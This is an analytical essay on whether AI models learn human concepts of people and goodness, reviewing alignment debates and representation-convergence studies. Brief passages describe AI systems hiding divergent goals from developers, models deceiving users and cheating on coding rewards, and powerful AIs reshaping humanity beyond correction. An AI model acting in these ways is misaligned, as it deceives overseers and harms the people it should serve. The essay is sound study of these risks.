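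Carlsmith claims only that this makes human-like motives more likely. He finds some encouragement in research on how neural networks work internally, which often turns up patterns that humans can interpret, though researchers are bound to notice these more than patterns they can't interpret. He is also impressed that fairly simple training has produced good behaviour in situations somewhat unlike the training examples. He thinks people who treated the outbursts of Microsoft's Bing chatbot as evidence that alignment is hard should count the rarity of such incidents as evidence that it is easier.

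Others argue mainly from good behaviour. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, agarriga argues that the record of language models shows that getting AIs to do what their developers intend is basically happening, and compares the models to a very clever and somewhat naive twelve-year-old. The comparison fits much of what users see, but a model that cared only about its raters' approval would be just as pleasant to talk to.

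Carlsmith still thinks partly alien motives are likely, and he accepts that if a powerful system pursues slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as it can, the result will be worth almost nothing to humans. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares because he wants developers to instead build AIs that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to seize power. Such AIs could be reliable enough even with somewhat strange motives, just as an image classifier can be reliable enough for practical use despite making some mistakes that no human would.

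His argument therefore supports the claim that care can attach to a human concept much more than the claim that this care would survive. In the opening case, nobody can correct the system anymore, which is the situation he most wants to avoid. A slight error in the system's concept of people would then matter a great deal, unless some of its care was for the right thing.

### A natural abstraction of good

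davidad, a programme director at the British research agency ARIA, goes further than any of them. In a 2026 dialogue with Alfour, he claims that language models have grasped a natural abstraction of good, and he places the change somewhere between the abilities of GPT-4 and those of Claude Opus 4.5. On his account, earlier models only reflected human values back at people, while newer ones understand what it is to be good. He attributes this to how models become capable, since the most efficient way involved learning nearly all human concepts and then correcting them to make them more coherent.

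He used to think otherwise. AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in 2016 persuaded him that a machine could become a brilliant strategist without any moral sense, and he still thinks that an AI trained from scratch to win would be dangerous. In a second dialogue, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, Vals and davidad discuss why language models might be different. Pointing an AI at goodness takes an enormous amount of information, perhaps gigabits. No hand-written reward could supply that much, but human literature contains it. Once a model has absorbed this information, davidad expects a wide range of starting points to lead towards the same place, as water from anywhere in a basin runs to the bottom. He still puts the risk at 5 to 8 per cent, which he calls unacceptable.

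Gabriel Alfour, whose projects encourage people to coordinate on slowing AI progress, denies that any human or machine has found such an abstraction. He argues that if goodness were like integration in mathematics, we would have an agreed definition of it and known solutions to whole classes of moral problems. He would also expect progress on how to bring up children, on abortion and euthanasia, and on getting large groups to cooperate. He and davidad disagreed about abortion, the first of these cases they discussed. In davidad's view, abortion in the first few weeks has almost no moral weight, but Alfour objected that it has real weight for many people.

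In reply, davidad pointed out that people could calculate the area of a circle centuries before anyone defined an integral. Physicists have not reconciled quantum mechanics with general relativity either, and few people conclude from this that there are no laws of physics. These examples fairly answer the charge that moral disagreement disproves the abstraction, but they are not evidence that it exists. He does make a testable prediction that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas will have dissolved by 2032.

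The evidence davidad now has is harder to assess, since it comes largely from well over a thousand hours of talking to models, and he says that question-and-answer benchmarks cannot measure what he has found. Alfour would give more weight to somebody who had put models into many real moral situations and recorded how they acted. He also thinks that long conversations with a model change the person as much as they inform him. A model could learn what humans believe about goodness more easily than it could learn goodness itself, and its failures would become harder to notice as models improve. Vendrov writes in *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform* that either the models have misled one of the people who understood the dangers best, or the technical problem is close to solved. Some people replied with a position in between, such as that the conversations are real evidence but davidad is overconfident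 about it.

The models' record of deception is a more direct difficulty. Alfour says they regularly lie to him, and davidad agrees models in 2026 often try to deceive their users. He attributes this partly to training on coding tasks that rewarded cheating, and partly to hostile instructions from the companies that deploy the models. He distinguishes between learning the abstraction, acting on it by default, and acting on it even when someone is trying to prevent this, much as a student who understands calculus can still make mistakes in an exam. The distinction is reasonable, but inherited care depends on what models reliably do, and davidad claims much less about that than about what they understand.

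Davidad is unusually confident that models will move closer to the good as they improve themselves, because he sees self-improvement as a kind of reflection and thinks reflection has that effect on a mind. Vendrov's commenters doubt that any conclusion about today's models would survive a major change in how AIs work. One compares the situation to evolution checking that the hindbrain was well behaved and then adding the prefrontal cortex.

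But his idea of the good differs from human values. Vals and davidad discuss his view that it is a policy that minds in many different universes would settle on without contact, and that it would leave everyone at least as well off while bringing diverse minds together. He expects it to include compassion and a rejection of coercion, which is promising for people alive now. He also thinks it is a mistake to try to keep recognisably human systems in control of the distant future. An AI could therefore fulfil his hopes fully and still care about people in a way that many of them would not have chosen. One reader of the dialogue called the theory a promissory note and asked whether its idea of good was compatible with human flourishing in the near term.

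## The pessimistic case: an AI that cares about something else it calls human

Pessimists can accept that language models understand people well and still expect an AI's inherited care to do people little good. They have three reasons, which they often mix in a single argument. The AI's concept of a human may differ from ours. It may share our concept, but take humans apart and build something it likes better. Or it may care about humans, but in one of the many ways that would ruin their lives. Evidence that AIs share human concepts weakens the first reason much more than the other two.

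### A different concept of "human"

Wentworth wrote *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* to find the smallest change in his own beliefs that would make him expect what Yudkowsky expects. His best guess was that he would have to stop believing in natural abstractions. If he did, he would consider a 99 per cent chance of doom entirely reasonable.

Wentworth's reconstruction begins with an extreme case, in which nobody can translate human concepts faithfully into the AI's internal language, perhaps because the translation would be too long to fit inside the system. If the AI wanted to keep humans around, it would mean its own version of humans, so it could replace us with something that takes fewer resources. Instructions would not help, because the AI could not represent what the words mean to us. It would also realise that its goals would diverge from ours, which would give it a reason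 to hide its intentions. Wentworth calls this an oversimplification. In the more realistic version, a translation exists but is long, so developers would need great precision to get it into the AI.

Readers doubted that an AI could deal with people so skilfully without understanding them in human terms. Wentworth answered with the example of an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. Its model includes people, since they consist of quantum fields, but doesn't represent them as people. To answer exam questions, the AI simulates what would follow from each sound its speaker could make, and makes the sounds that lead to a good mark. Wentworth was playing devil's advocate, and his own median expectation is closer to the readers'.

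One of them suggested that this AI could still learn what people mean by a word by predicting how they would answer if it asked. Another commenter replied that this works only while there is a real person whose answer the AI can predict. Without one, the commenter argued, the AI must rely on an internal stand-in for human judgement, which matched real judgements during training but might otherwise be nothing like a person. Developers could not test for this, because the problem arises only when they are absent. The other side answered that any system trained to predict text would get plenty of practice at extracting people's opinions from its simulations, and that someone could always be present.

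In the opening case, people still exist when the system becomes too powerful to correct, so it could ask them. But it would have to care more about their answers than about its stand-in, and the two would have matched throughout training.

### Electrons, marriages and values

Yudkowsky's comment under the post is milder than the view Wentworth attributes to him. In a 2022 list of dangers, he had called AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In 2024 he expected an AI's concepts for simply predicting the natural world, such as electrons, to overlap noticeably with ours. He expected less overlap in concepts about actions and what things can be used for, and the least in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, instead of "easy to understand", an AI might have categories for how well each of seven kinds of method works on a problem. He allowed that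 "easy to understand" might be general enough for an AI to have some equivalent. One reader who compared the two statements warned against treating either as exact, since Yudkowsky is not particularly happy with the 2022 list.

"Human" is more reflective in some uses than in others. A list in the same discussion classes "appealing" as reflective, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as not. As a name for a kind of body, "human" belongs with "apple", since a learner can identify human bodies from anatomy and DNA without referring to its own mind. But people also think of one another as possible friends, employees or opponents, and an AI with different senses and abilities would have different uses for people. When "human" means a being whose interests count, it is closer to being reflective, because people judge whose interests count partly by whether they recognise a mind like their own. The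 classification of "marriage" proved contentious. One reader pointed out that after an annulment and a divorce, a Catholic priest might say that two people were never married, while others would say they were.

Values look more clearly reflective. One commenter argued that this is because people care a great deal about their own emotional states and want some control over their own futures. A robot built to minimise blue in the world has a goal that involves neither. Another commenter doubted that this puts human values out of an AI's reach. "Easy to understand" can be restated as a fact about the speaker, and people could learn what an extraterrestrial species finds easy, or considers ethical, without sharing any of its psychology.

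A further reply makes the same point about prediction. Human values depend on what goes on in people's heads, but so does anything else that people strongly influence. Treating people as if they were pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict them, so an AI that has to predict them well should represent those goals fairly explicitly. It might also represent what people would come to value if they thought for longer, much as someone can guess what a young cousin will care about when older. When a critic objected that people's professed values differ from what they actually pursue, the commenter answered that an AI would need to represent both, because it is easier to predict the mistakes students will make on a maths problem if you know the right answer.

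This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an AI will have no concept of human values, but it doesn't address whether the AI would care about those values. The commenter recognised this and saw little reason for an AI's own values to be related to these representations in a way we would like.

Another commenter argued that the extreme version of the alien view is self-defeating, because an AI that could make no sense of human concepts could not learn from human science either. It would have to repeat centuries of experiments, and in the meantime it would be poor at manipulating people. If it understood us well enough to use our physics, it could probably understand our values too. That seems right for systems that learn mainly from human text. It does not rule out the milder version, in which the AI understands us but its own goals are still defined by different concepts.

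Nobody in the discussion could say how different from humans an AI must be to be dangerous. One participant asked whether two random humans would have the same problem if one became vastly more powerful, since their brains also differ. The reply was that humans share an architecture, so the differences between them are smaller. The participant accepted this and asked for an argument that the differences between humans and AIs are large enough to be dangerous. The request is fair, and pessimists would need to meet it before the argument from alien concepts could justify anything like 99 per cent.

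The disagreement between davidad and Alfour in their *Dialogue* bears on the claim that values are reflective. davidad says the best people in history came closer than most to the natural abstraction of good, but that it is not defined by reference to them. If he is right, the abstraction is not reflective in Yudkowsky's sense, and an AI with a very different mind could share it. It would also not be the same thing as human values, so Yudkowsky could still be right about those. Alfour sees many policies that lead to good results in different circumstances, and no single point they converge on. He reports that language models give contradictory answers about which policies are good, depending on the prompt. But he thinks humans are confused about this too, so the contradictions are weak evidence that the models' concept differs from ours.

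Even if "human" were a perfect natural abstraction, so that an AI had no trouble telling which bodies were human, the AI could still have a different idea of what was good for them.

### Taking the concept apart

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about alignment on LessWrong, accepts much of the optimistic view. He expects an AI to learn a concept of niceness that matches ours, to the extent that niceness is a natural abstraction, and he thinks part of its values might well attach to that concept. But "niceness" and "human" both have parts, and he worries that an AI able to work with those parts could combine them with others to make something that satisfies its values better but may be worthless to us.

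He compares this to someone who loves the culture of their homeland overall but dislikes parts of it. If they could rewrite any detail of the culture, they would keep what they liked, but they would probably change so much else that the result no longer resembled the original. Other people who had loved the same culture for different reasons might find the new version abhorrent.

Animals are his other main example. People like dogs, but many would like them to be prettier, more obedient and less messy. Some would turn predators into vegetarians to spare their prey. Others see no moral worth in animals and would be content with robots that were easy to reprogram. Given enough power, cultures that love animals could therefore end up with creatures that scored well on everything they loved about animals but were not animals in the original sense.

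The example works better for dogs in general than for a particular dog. Many owners would refuse to exchange their own dog for a more obedient one, although they do train and neuter it. Ruthenis makes a similar exception for friends, since most people would not use godlike power to take their friends apart and rebuild them to their own taste. He thinks humans learned to care well for others over thousands of years, as people who were cared for badly pushed back and had enough power to make the carers listen. A medieval person with superintelligent power, he thinks, would probably have made life miserable for the people they loved. AI training involves much less pushback, so he expects an AI to care about humans more the way we care about animals or cultures than the way we care about friends.

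One commenter hoped that caring about someone as a friend might itself be a natural abstraction, in which one mind's goals simply include a link to another's. Someone replied that human friendship is more complicated. It developed as a way to form alliances, people stop valuing a friend who betrays them, and they take some account of how useful the friend is. A simpler, more unconditional friendship might suit us better in an AI, but then humans would not be an example of how it could arise by itself.

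The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies describes another way an AI's care could change, through the influence of its other preferences. Even committed conservationists might remove child-killing mosquitoes and agonising parasites from nature if they could, because they care about more than preserving it. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humanity would have other preferences, and might preserve a version of humanity it had edited to suit them better. This answers Christiano's argument that a mind with very many preferences is likely to have a kind one among them. His argument is strongest if the preferences are independent, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to distort one another.

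Reflection could also change what an AI cares about. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares imagines an AI that is nice only when a smiling human is in front of its camera. When the AI notices this, it might extend its niceness to people it cannot see, as we would hope, or it might decide that the whole tendency is a mistake and remove it. The strength of a preference before reflection is a poor guide to whether it will survive. Someone who greatly enjoys sneering at their opponents, and has only a slight doubt about it, may still side with the doubt on reflection. Soares says that his specific examples are implausible and are meant to illustrate how sensitive the outcome is to small differences in the way a mind resolves its inconsistencies.

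He also gives a reason to expect such differences. Humans may understand other people using the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves, which would make it easy for someone else's imagined pain to hurt. An AI may have nothing closely resembling pain, and may model people in a very different format from the one it uses to model itself. It could then respond to the same incentives without developing empathy.

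These are arguments for uncertainty more than for a bad outcome, since the AI with the camera could generalise as we would. They would be almost as strong if "human" were a perfect natural abstraction. Ruthenis's AI could know that its new creatures were not human and would still make them, because it valued a set of features that humans happened to have. A shared concept would protect people only if the AI also cared about the individuals it covered, and did not want to improve them in ways they would hate.

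### The many ways of caring

Soares accepts that if an AI used even a trillionth of its resources to satisfy the preferences of existing weak beings in precisely the right way, people alive now would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he doubts that an AI would do it in that way. For example, satisfying a baby's preferences may or may not mean letting the baby grow up. With adults, the AI could go by what they say they want, what their choices suggest, or what they would want if they were wiser and knew more. Soares thinks a superintelligence could work out which of these interpretations we would endorse, but he doubts that it would happen to prefer that one.

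Ruthenis raises a related problem with the idea of a human as a single agent whose preferences an AI could serve. A person's passing urges, considered statements and the conclusions they would reach after years of reflection can all differ. An AI that took those urges to be the real person might fill the universe with copies of people's mental states, frozen in a moment of bliss.

The supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies has a longer list of bad outcomes, including the paradise for nematodes and the wish that ends humanity. A more careful wish-granting AI separates people so that they cannot kill each other, but all except the most cautious ruin their minds or lives with badly chosen wishes. Another AI builds a small habitable world and satisfies all our apparent preferences, including those for spite and vengeance that we might have outgrown. An AI that lets humanity change could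 still steer the changes towards its own odd tastes. If people were instead governed by the values of the 2020s, they would find those values more and more of a burden as they grew wiser over tens of thousands of years. If the AI digitises everybody and then leaves them alone, the first people to master their new environment may rule it until the stars die out. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI would probably never care about us even this much, and that if it did, the result would be stranger than any of these.

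They also argue that partly good values are not the same as a small amount of fully good values. An AI that shared every human value except the love of novelty might repeat the same best day forever. They consider this case unrealistic, since engineers skilled enough to instil all the other values could almost surely stop the AI from acting before they had finished. But it shows why an AI that behaves well 95 per cent of the time need not be 95 per cent of the way to giving people a good future.

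According to a footnote in the supplement, developers would not need to list everything humans value. They could instead try to aim the AI at humanity and whatever humans are trying to do, which is a somewhat easier target to hit. Yudkowsky and Soares think people could in principle do this one day, but not with current training methods. Developers would still need the right notions of "humanity" and of what humans are trying to do. Natural abstractions would help a good deal, since each notion would be easier to specify if the AI already had it.

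Christiano thinks the picture of a narrow target is misleading. He argues that ordinary people would try something else if their help was strongly unwelcome, and that they could avoid killing the recipients without a theory of what the recipients would want after ideal reflection. He concedes that some utilitarians might "help" in a way the recipients considered as bad as murder, but he thinks this is unusual. Yudkowsky has himself acknowledged that a nice person trapped in a computer run by very slow aliens would not slaughter them to escape, even if the aliens' society practised something like factory farming.

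Soares replied that he was less concerned about help that people would refuse than about creatures with inconsistent preferences who approve of every step and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. He compared them to teenagers who gain the power to commit permanently to their foolish philosophies. He also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He guessed that if we met a young alien civilisation, we would be tempted to teach it the meaning of friendship instead of simply giving it what it wanted.

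Another participant asked why we could not just leave the aliens alone if we were afraid of harming them. This is a sensible fallback, and an AI that adopted it would avoid most of the outcomes in the supplement, but not the digital dictatorship, which comes about because the AI leaves people alone. Somebody else pointed out that people's wish not to die is so simple and deep that almost any measure of their preferences should detect it. That makes extinction less likely, but an AI could still keep people alive and change them beyond recognition.

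The exchange made Soares somewhat more inclined to think that an AI would keep living people alive but warp them, instead of killing them. He said the argument plausibly supported a chance of at least 1 in 1,000. He was also unsure whether he was more than 90 per cent confident in his view that most forms of slight caring end with people dead.

Christiano's reply is persuasive about an AI that treats people's objections as reasons to stop. But inherited care might not include that disposition, even in an AI with a perfect concept of "human." Such an AI could understand every objection and still go by what it thought was good for us.

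## The middle view: convergence that depends on shared data and pressures

An AI could share our concept of people because we both learned from similar material under similar demands, even if the world did not force that concept on either of us. The match would be real, but a change in the material or the demands could end it. In the opening case, the young model's slight preference would really concern people, but its successor's might not, even if nobody had made a mistake in training the first model.

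### Sharks, dolphins and concepts

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, names this view and explains it by analogy with biology. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs had very different ancestors but look alike, because all of them needed to swim fast without wasting energy. Biologists call this convergent evolution. The shared shape also depends on having a backbone, which evolved only once. Squid, which have no backbone, hunt in the same water but look nothing like sharks.

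The post predicts that learners will converge on the same concepts when they have similar data, face similar pressures and have few good solutions available. Every learner faces the pressure of limited memory and computation. An atom-by-atom description of an apple would take about 10²⁵ numbers, but a handful, such as its position and momentum, are often enough if the learner treats the apple as a single object. Nearly any mind that deals with things of that size should therefore arrive at the idea of a solid object.

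How much learners must have in common depends on the concept. Aliens who live under the same physics should discover arithmetic and geometry. If they also live at roughly our scale, they will probably have concepts like tools, containers and agents. On this view, they would have our concepts of apples, chairs, money and promises only if they studied Earth or learned from human data. By the same reasoning, "human" belongs with "apple", since only a learner that had come across humans would need it. "Person" might be more widely shared, to the extent that it just means an agent.

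In this account, Wentworth's natural latents are one of several causes of convergence, operating where the world itself supplies a stable summary. But agreement between similar learners does not show whether the world or their similarity produced it. Image classifiers, for example, agree with people about ordinary photographs but can fail badly after tiny deliberate changes to them. They match human judgement much better if their designers make them classify each picture consistently at several resolutions, so photographs alone were not enough to give them human-like concepts.

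The author is mainly concerned with the concept of goodness. Some people believe that models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 have found a natural abstraction of good, and davidad believes this of later models. If the concept is only convergent, a model could agree with people about goodness in very many cases and still diverge from them once a powerful system pursued its version hard. The author does not know which is true. Models would probably behave well today in either case, so their good behaviour is weak evidence about what happens later.

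One reader could not see a clear difference between the two hypotheses, arguing that learners only need to share the pressures to predict well and use resources efficiently, which nearly every mind faces. The reader still doubted that "good" was a natural abstraction. Another commenter suggested that human moral instincts are adaptations to life as intelligent primates who cooperate in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. Every human culture might then share an idea of good that intelligent creatures with the social life of ants would lack. Somebody replied that instincts and concepts are separate, since people understand complete altruism without being completely altruistic. That is a good reason to think an AI could learn our concept of good without our evolutionary history, though it would not necessarily acquire the motive to act on it.

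### What a concept is for

*Abstractions are not Natural*, an earlier essay, goes further and argues that minds share concepts almost entirely because they are similar to one another. Some of its examples are easy for Wentworth's side to accept. A robot with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue", and someone who has never encountered a laptop will have no concept of one. The harder example involves two learners that differ only in what they want.

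The essay imagines a game on a grid of 36 squares, each either black or white. The player moves a cursor around the grid and can change the colour of the square under it. It scores a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half. A player with plenty of memory can store a separate rule for each square and needs no general concepts. A player with little memory will probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", because they make its program much shorter. A second player with equally little memory scores instead for white squares around the edge and black squares in the middle. It would have a use for "edge" and "middle" but not for the two halves, although it sees the same grid.

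A defender of natural abstractions replied in the comments that this kind of disagreement would count against the hypothesis if it occurred between highly capable, general-purpose minds. Narrower minds use only some of the natural abstractions, and their goals influence which ones. As they become more capable, they learn the rest. For example, humans cannot see infrared or radio waves but developed concepts of both once they could use them. The defender said a mind could manage without natural abstractions, but using them is much more efficient.

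This is a fair answer to the grid game, which gives neither player any reason to become more general. It also makes the hypothesis harder to test now, because the hypothesis then applies most strongly to minds more capable than any we can examine. An AI that had every natural abstraction available could still care about a different concept that its training had made more useful. For example, when a model is trained on human ratings, the concept of what makes a person approve is constantly useful, much more so than the concept of a person whom nobody is asking about.

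Another version of the middle view attributes convergence to shared data. Today's models learn from sentences that people chose to write and photographs that people chose to take. Even satellite images and medical scans come from instruments that people designed to detect what they thought was important. Adding more kinds of data gives a model a fuller picture of what humans record, which may not be a fuller picture of the world. If separately trained models agree, their agreement could therefore reflect human choices about what to record.

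### How to measure whether two networks agree

Researchers can compare two networks by checking which things each represents as similar. They can't simply compare them number by number, because the networks may differ in size and the 300th number in one need not correspond to the 300th in the other. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) uses a method called mutual nearest neighbours, which can compare a model trained only on pictures with one trained only on text.

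1. Collect a set of n pictures with captions. The usual test has 1,024 of them from Wikipedia.
2. Give the pictures to the vision model and the captions to the language model. For each item, record the activity in one layer of each network as a list of numbers.
3. For each picture, find the k other pictures whose lists are most similar to its own. Do the same for its caption among the other captions. The usual choice is k = 10.
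4. Count how many items appear in both sets of neighbours, and divide by k.
5. Average the result over all n items.

In symbols, if Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the two sets of neighbours for item i:

score = (1/n) × Σᵢ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

Two networks with the same neighbours for every item would score 1. Unrelated networks would score about k/(n − 1) by chance, which is just under 0.01 in the usual test. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for one vision model and one language model, meaning that on average fewer than one and a half of a picture's ten nearest neighbours were also neighbours of its caption. The score is about 14 times the chance level, so the two models clearly have something in common, but most of their neighbours differ.

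### The Platonic representation hypothesis and its re-tests

Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the hypothesis after Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. They compared 78 vision models and found that those that performed well on a wide range of tasks represented pictures more similarly than weaker ones did. Better language models also matched vision models more closely. Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that the two kinds of model align because "they're both shadows of the same world".

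The paper offers three reasons to expect this trend. Fewer representations are suitable for a model that has to do many tasks, and a larger model is more likely to be able to reach the best one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the range further. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that convergence is limited because different senses carry different information. Touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

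If they are right, greater capability should bring an AI's concept of people closer to that of other capable minds, whereas pessimists fear the opposite. Later tests support a weaker conclusion.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can look more alike just because they are larger. On some measures, networks that use more numbers to describe each item get higher similarity scores even when they are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more opportunities to get a high score by chance.

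To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, then repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. A real score counted only to the extent that it exceeded about 95 per cent of the shuffled scores. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Linear CKA, a common measure, compares the overall pattern of similarities among all the items. Its correlation with the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that capable models increasingly agree about which things are close together, but not about how close they are. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

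You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. For each model, they computed the shortest set of links connecting all the items in a single network, then counted the links each pair of models shared. After the same correction for chance, all 204 pairs shared significantly more links than unrelated models would.

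The agreement weakened when You and colleagues also required the models to agree about distances. When a 10 per cent mismatch in distance reduced a shared neighbour's contribution to the score by about 60 per cent, the average score fell to 39 per cent of its original level. When a mismatch of only 1 per cent had about the same effect, the average fell to 6 per cent. A stricter test was bound to lower the scores, so the more informative result is that the advantage of more capable models also shrank as the test became stricter.

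Koepke and colleagues changed the number of items instead. In a set of only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be some other vehicle, because there is nothing closer. In a set of millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model can find a caption about the same make of car. Both choices are reasonable, but they do not match. With 15 million items, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

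Part of this fall comes from the measure. As *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out, an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger set, so the test becomes stricter as the set grows. When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours at 1 per cent of the items, the score stayed stable. But even with only ten neighbours, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still agreed well on the large sets, so similar models could pass the stricter test, while pairs of a vision model and a language model mostly failed it.

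The same researchers checked whether the original trend continued in newer models, using 55 language models in all. The match with vision levelled off when they measured capability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, but still rose somewhat when they used tests closer to predicting the next word. More detailed captions improved the match, but only up to about 100 to 250 words. On linear CKA, which mostly reflects broad similarities, the match between pictures and text was 83 to 92 per cent of the match between vision models. On a measure that compares the full ordering of similarities, it was only 51 to 58 per cent.

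These results are more encouraging for "human" as a broad category than for its exact boundary. Two models could agree that people are unlike cars and still differ about which unusual beings are most like people. The gap between pictures and text may matter less for inherited care, because the system in the opening case learned from text and its successors probably will too. Koepke and colleagues compared six language models and found that they agreed closely even about fine distinctions within categories, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. A successor trained on similar text could therefore keep much of its predecessor's concept.

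There is also a philosophical objection to drawing conclusions from any of these scores. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures are not enough to show what the models represent. Two models might both group pictures of people together because they respond to people, or to something that usually accompanies people in the data. This is the pointer problem again, and a higher similarity score would not solve it if both models relied on the same proxy.

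### How people and models sort objects

The tests so far compare models with one another, but an AI's care depends on having a concept that matches the human one. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du et al., 2025) compares models' concepts with those of humans using an odd-one-out task, in which the chooser picks whichever of three objects is least like the other two. From enough of these choices, researchers can work out which objects the chooser treats as similar and which features seem to matter.

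Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects from language models, including one that could also process images. They summarised the choices with 66 dimensions, many of which people could interpret. The objects formed groups much like those in human judgements, and the dimensions corresponded to patterns of activity in human brain regions that respond to bodies, faces and places. Du and colleagues describe the models' concepts as similar to human ones in important ways, though not identical.

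Chen Shani and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, found a clearer difference between models and people. They compared models' internal representations of words with data from 1970s psychology experiments in which people judged how well items fitted a category. A robin, for example, seems a more typical bird than a penguin. The combined data covered 1,049 items in 34 categories. The models' representations formed broad groups that matched the human categories well above chance, but they only weakly reflected people's typicality judgements.

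Shani and colleagues also measured how efficiently each set of categories compressed the items, meaning how much it simplified them relative to the detail it lost. The models' categories were more efficient than people's, perhaps because people use the same concept for many purposes and need distinctions that a compact summary would discard. The comparison is limited because it used representations of single words, and a model may make finer distinctions when it reads a whole sentence. But if pressure to compress does shape concepts, as the convergent abstraction hypothesis holds, humans and models seem to respond to it differently. An AI with a more compact concept of "human" than ours might recognise typical people reliably but unusual ones less reliably.

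A model's agreement with people can also come from how researchers compare them. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) examined how networks represent images of the same 1,854 objects. Before any adjustment, the similarities between objects in one network typically correlated at only 0.2 to 0.5 with those in another. Adjusting each network to fit human odd-one-out choices made the networks much more alike, because the human judgements gave them a common structure they had lacked. Du and colleagues avoided this problem by analysing the models' own choices, but those models had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

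### Nature's categories or inherited ones

Nearly all the models in these studies learned from data that people made. They could agree with us because people and models both learned the same structure in the world, or because the models copied our way of describing it. Similarity tests cannot distinguish these explanations, since both predict the same scores.

Controlled experiments confirm that shared data can make models more alike. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of small models from scratch and varied how many training examples each pair shared. More overlap generally produced more similar representations. The researchers also varied how much the models' tasks overlapped, using images that each contained a shape and a digit and varied in colour. Two models could see the same images while one learned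 to name the shapes and the other the digits, or they could learn to name some of the same features. Similarity tended to rise with task overlap too, and it was highest when models shared both data and tasks.

These results fit the middle view well, including its claim that concepts depend on the learner's task. They do not rule out that the world also shapes concepts, because small models trained on a few narrow tasks are under little pressure to learn its deeper structure.

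*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) looked for causes of convergence by comparing existing models. Across 435 pairs drawn from 30 models, representations were more similar when the less trained model in the pair had seen more text and more images. The paper's explanation is that more data reduces the noise in a model's representations, which would fit the Platonic hypothesis. But models trained on more data have usually also seen more of the same internet material, so the result is also compatible with copying.

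Comparing vision models with language models seems to offer a way around the problem of shared data, because one kind learns from pictures and the other from words. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) makes this argument, but concedes that today's large models can't be completely independent and that separating shared data from shared world structure remains an open question. The argument has some force, since a network cannot copy a sentence it has never read. But people choose what to photograph and usually put it in the middle of the frame, so a vision model can inherit part of our way of dividing up the world from images alone.

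The source of the concept may not matter much for the young model in the opening case, because a concept of people copied from us is still our concept, and care can attach to it. The source matters more for a successor that learns mainly from its own instruments or from text by other AIs. The new data should lead the successor back to "human" if it is a natural abstraction, but might not preserve the concept if it came only from our record.

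To separate the two explanations, a training set would have to include people but exclude everything people had said about them. It could be continuous recordings from automatic instruments at randomly chosen places, with no text, labels or intelligible speech. The instruments should also differ, because an ordinary camera detects roughly the light that humans see. One network might train on infrared and another on sonar, each only to predict its own recordings. Researchers could then use a few labelled examples to look for a concept of "human" in each network, and test it on apes, statues and people in unusual postures. If the concept's boundary matched the one people use, it could not have come from human descriptions. If the networks learned only something like "large warm animal", while a similar network trained on ordinary human data learned "human", the human record would be the likely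 source of the concept.

This would be much harder for "wellbeing", because no instrument records it directly. A simulated world might help, since its designers would know which categories best predicted what happened there. They could write a large body of text by imaginary inhabitants who used different categories, then train one network on the text alone, another on recordings of the world alone, and a third on both. If the third network kept using the inhabitants' categories even where others predicted the recordings better, that would be evidence that models can inherit concepts from text that don't fit the world well. The designers could then gradually reduce the share of text in its training and see how long it kept using those categories.

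## Is "human being" a natural kind?

A model that learned about people only from its own instruments would find the category "human" if the world clearly separated humans from everything else. Philosophers call a category a *natural kind* if its members share properties for a common underlying reason, so that learning about some of them supports conclusions about the rest. Gold is the usual example. All gold atoms have 79 protons and no other atoms do, which explains gold's color and melting point. Most philosophers of biology think that no species works like this. If "human" did, a capable learner could settle even the strangest cases of what counts as human by finding the right hidden property.

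### Why species lost their essences

An *essence* in this sense is a property that all and only the members of a kind have, and that explains their typical features. *Species*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains why evolution makes such a property very unlikely in a species. Suppose every living member of a species had a certain gene. Mutation, the reshuffling of genes in reproduction or chance could leave a future member without it, and that member would still belong to the species. To be an essence, the gene would also have to be absent from every other species for as long as life on Earth lasts. But related species inherit many of the same genes, and distant ones can evolve the same trait separately, as pandas and primates did with opposable thumbs.

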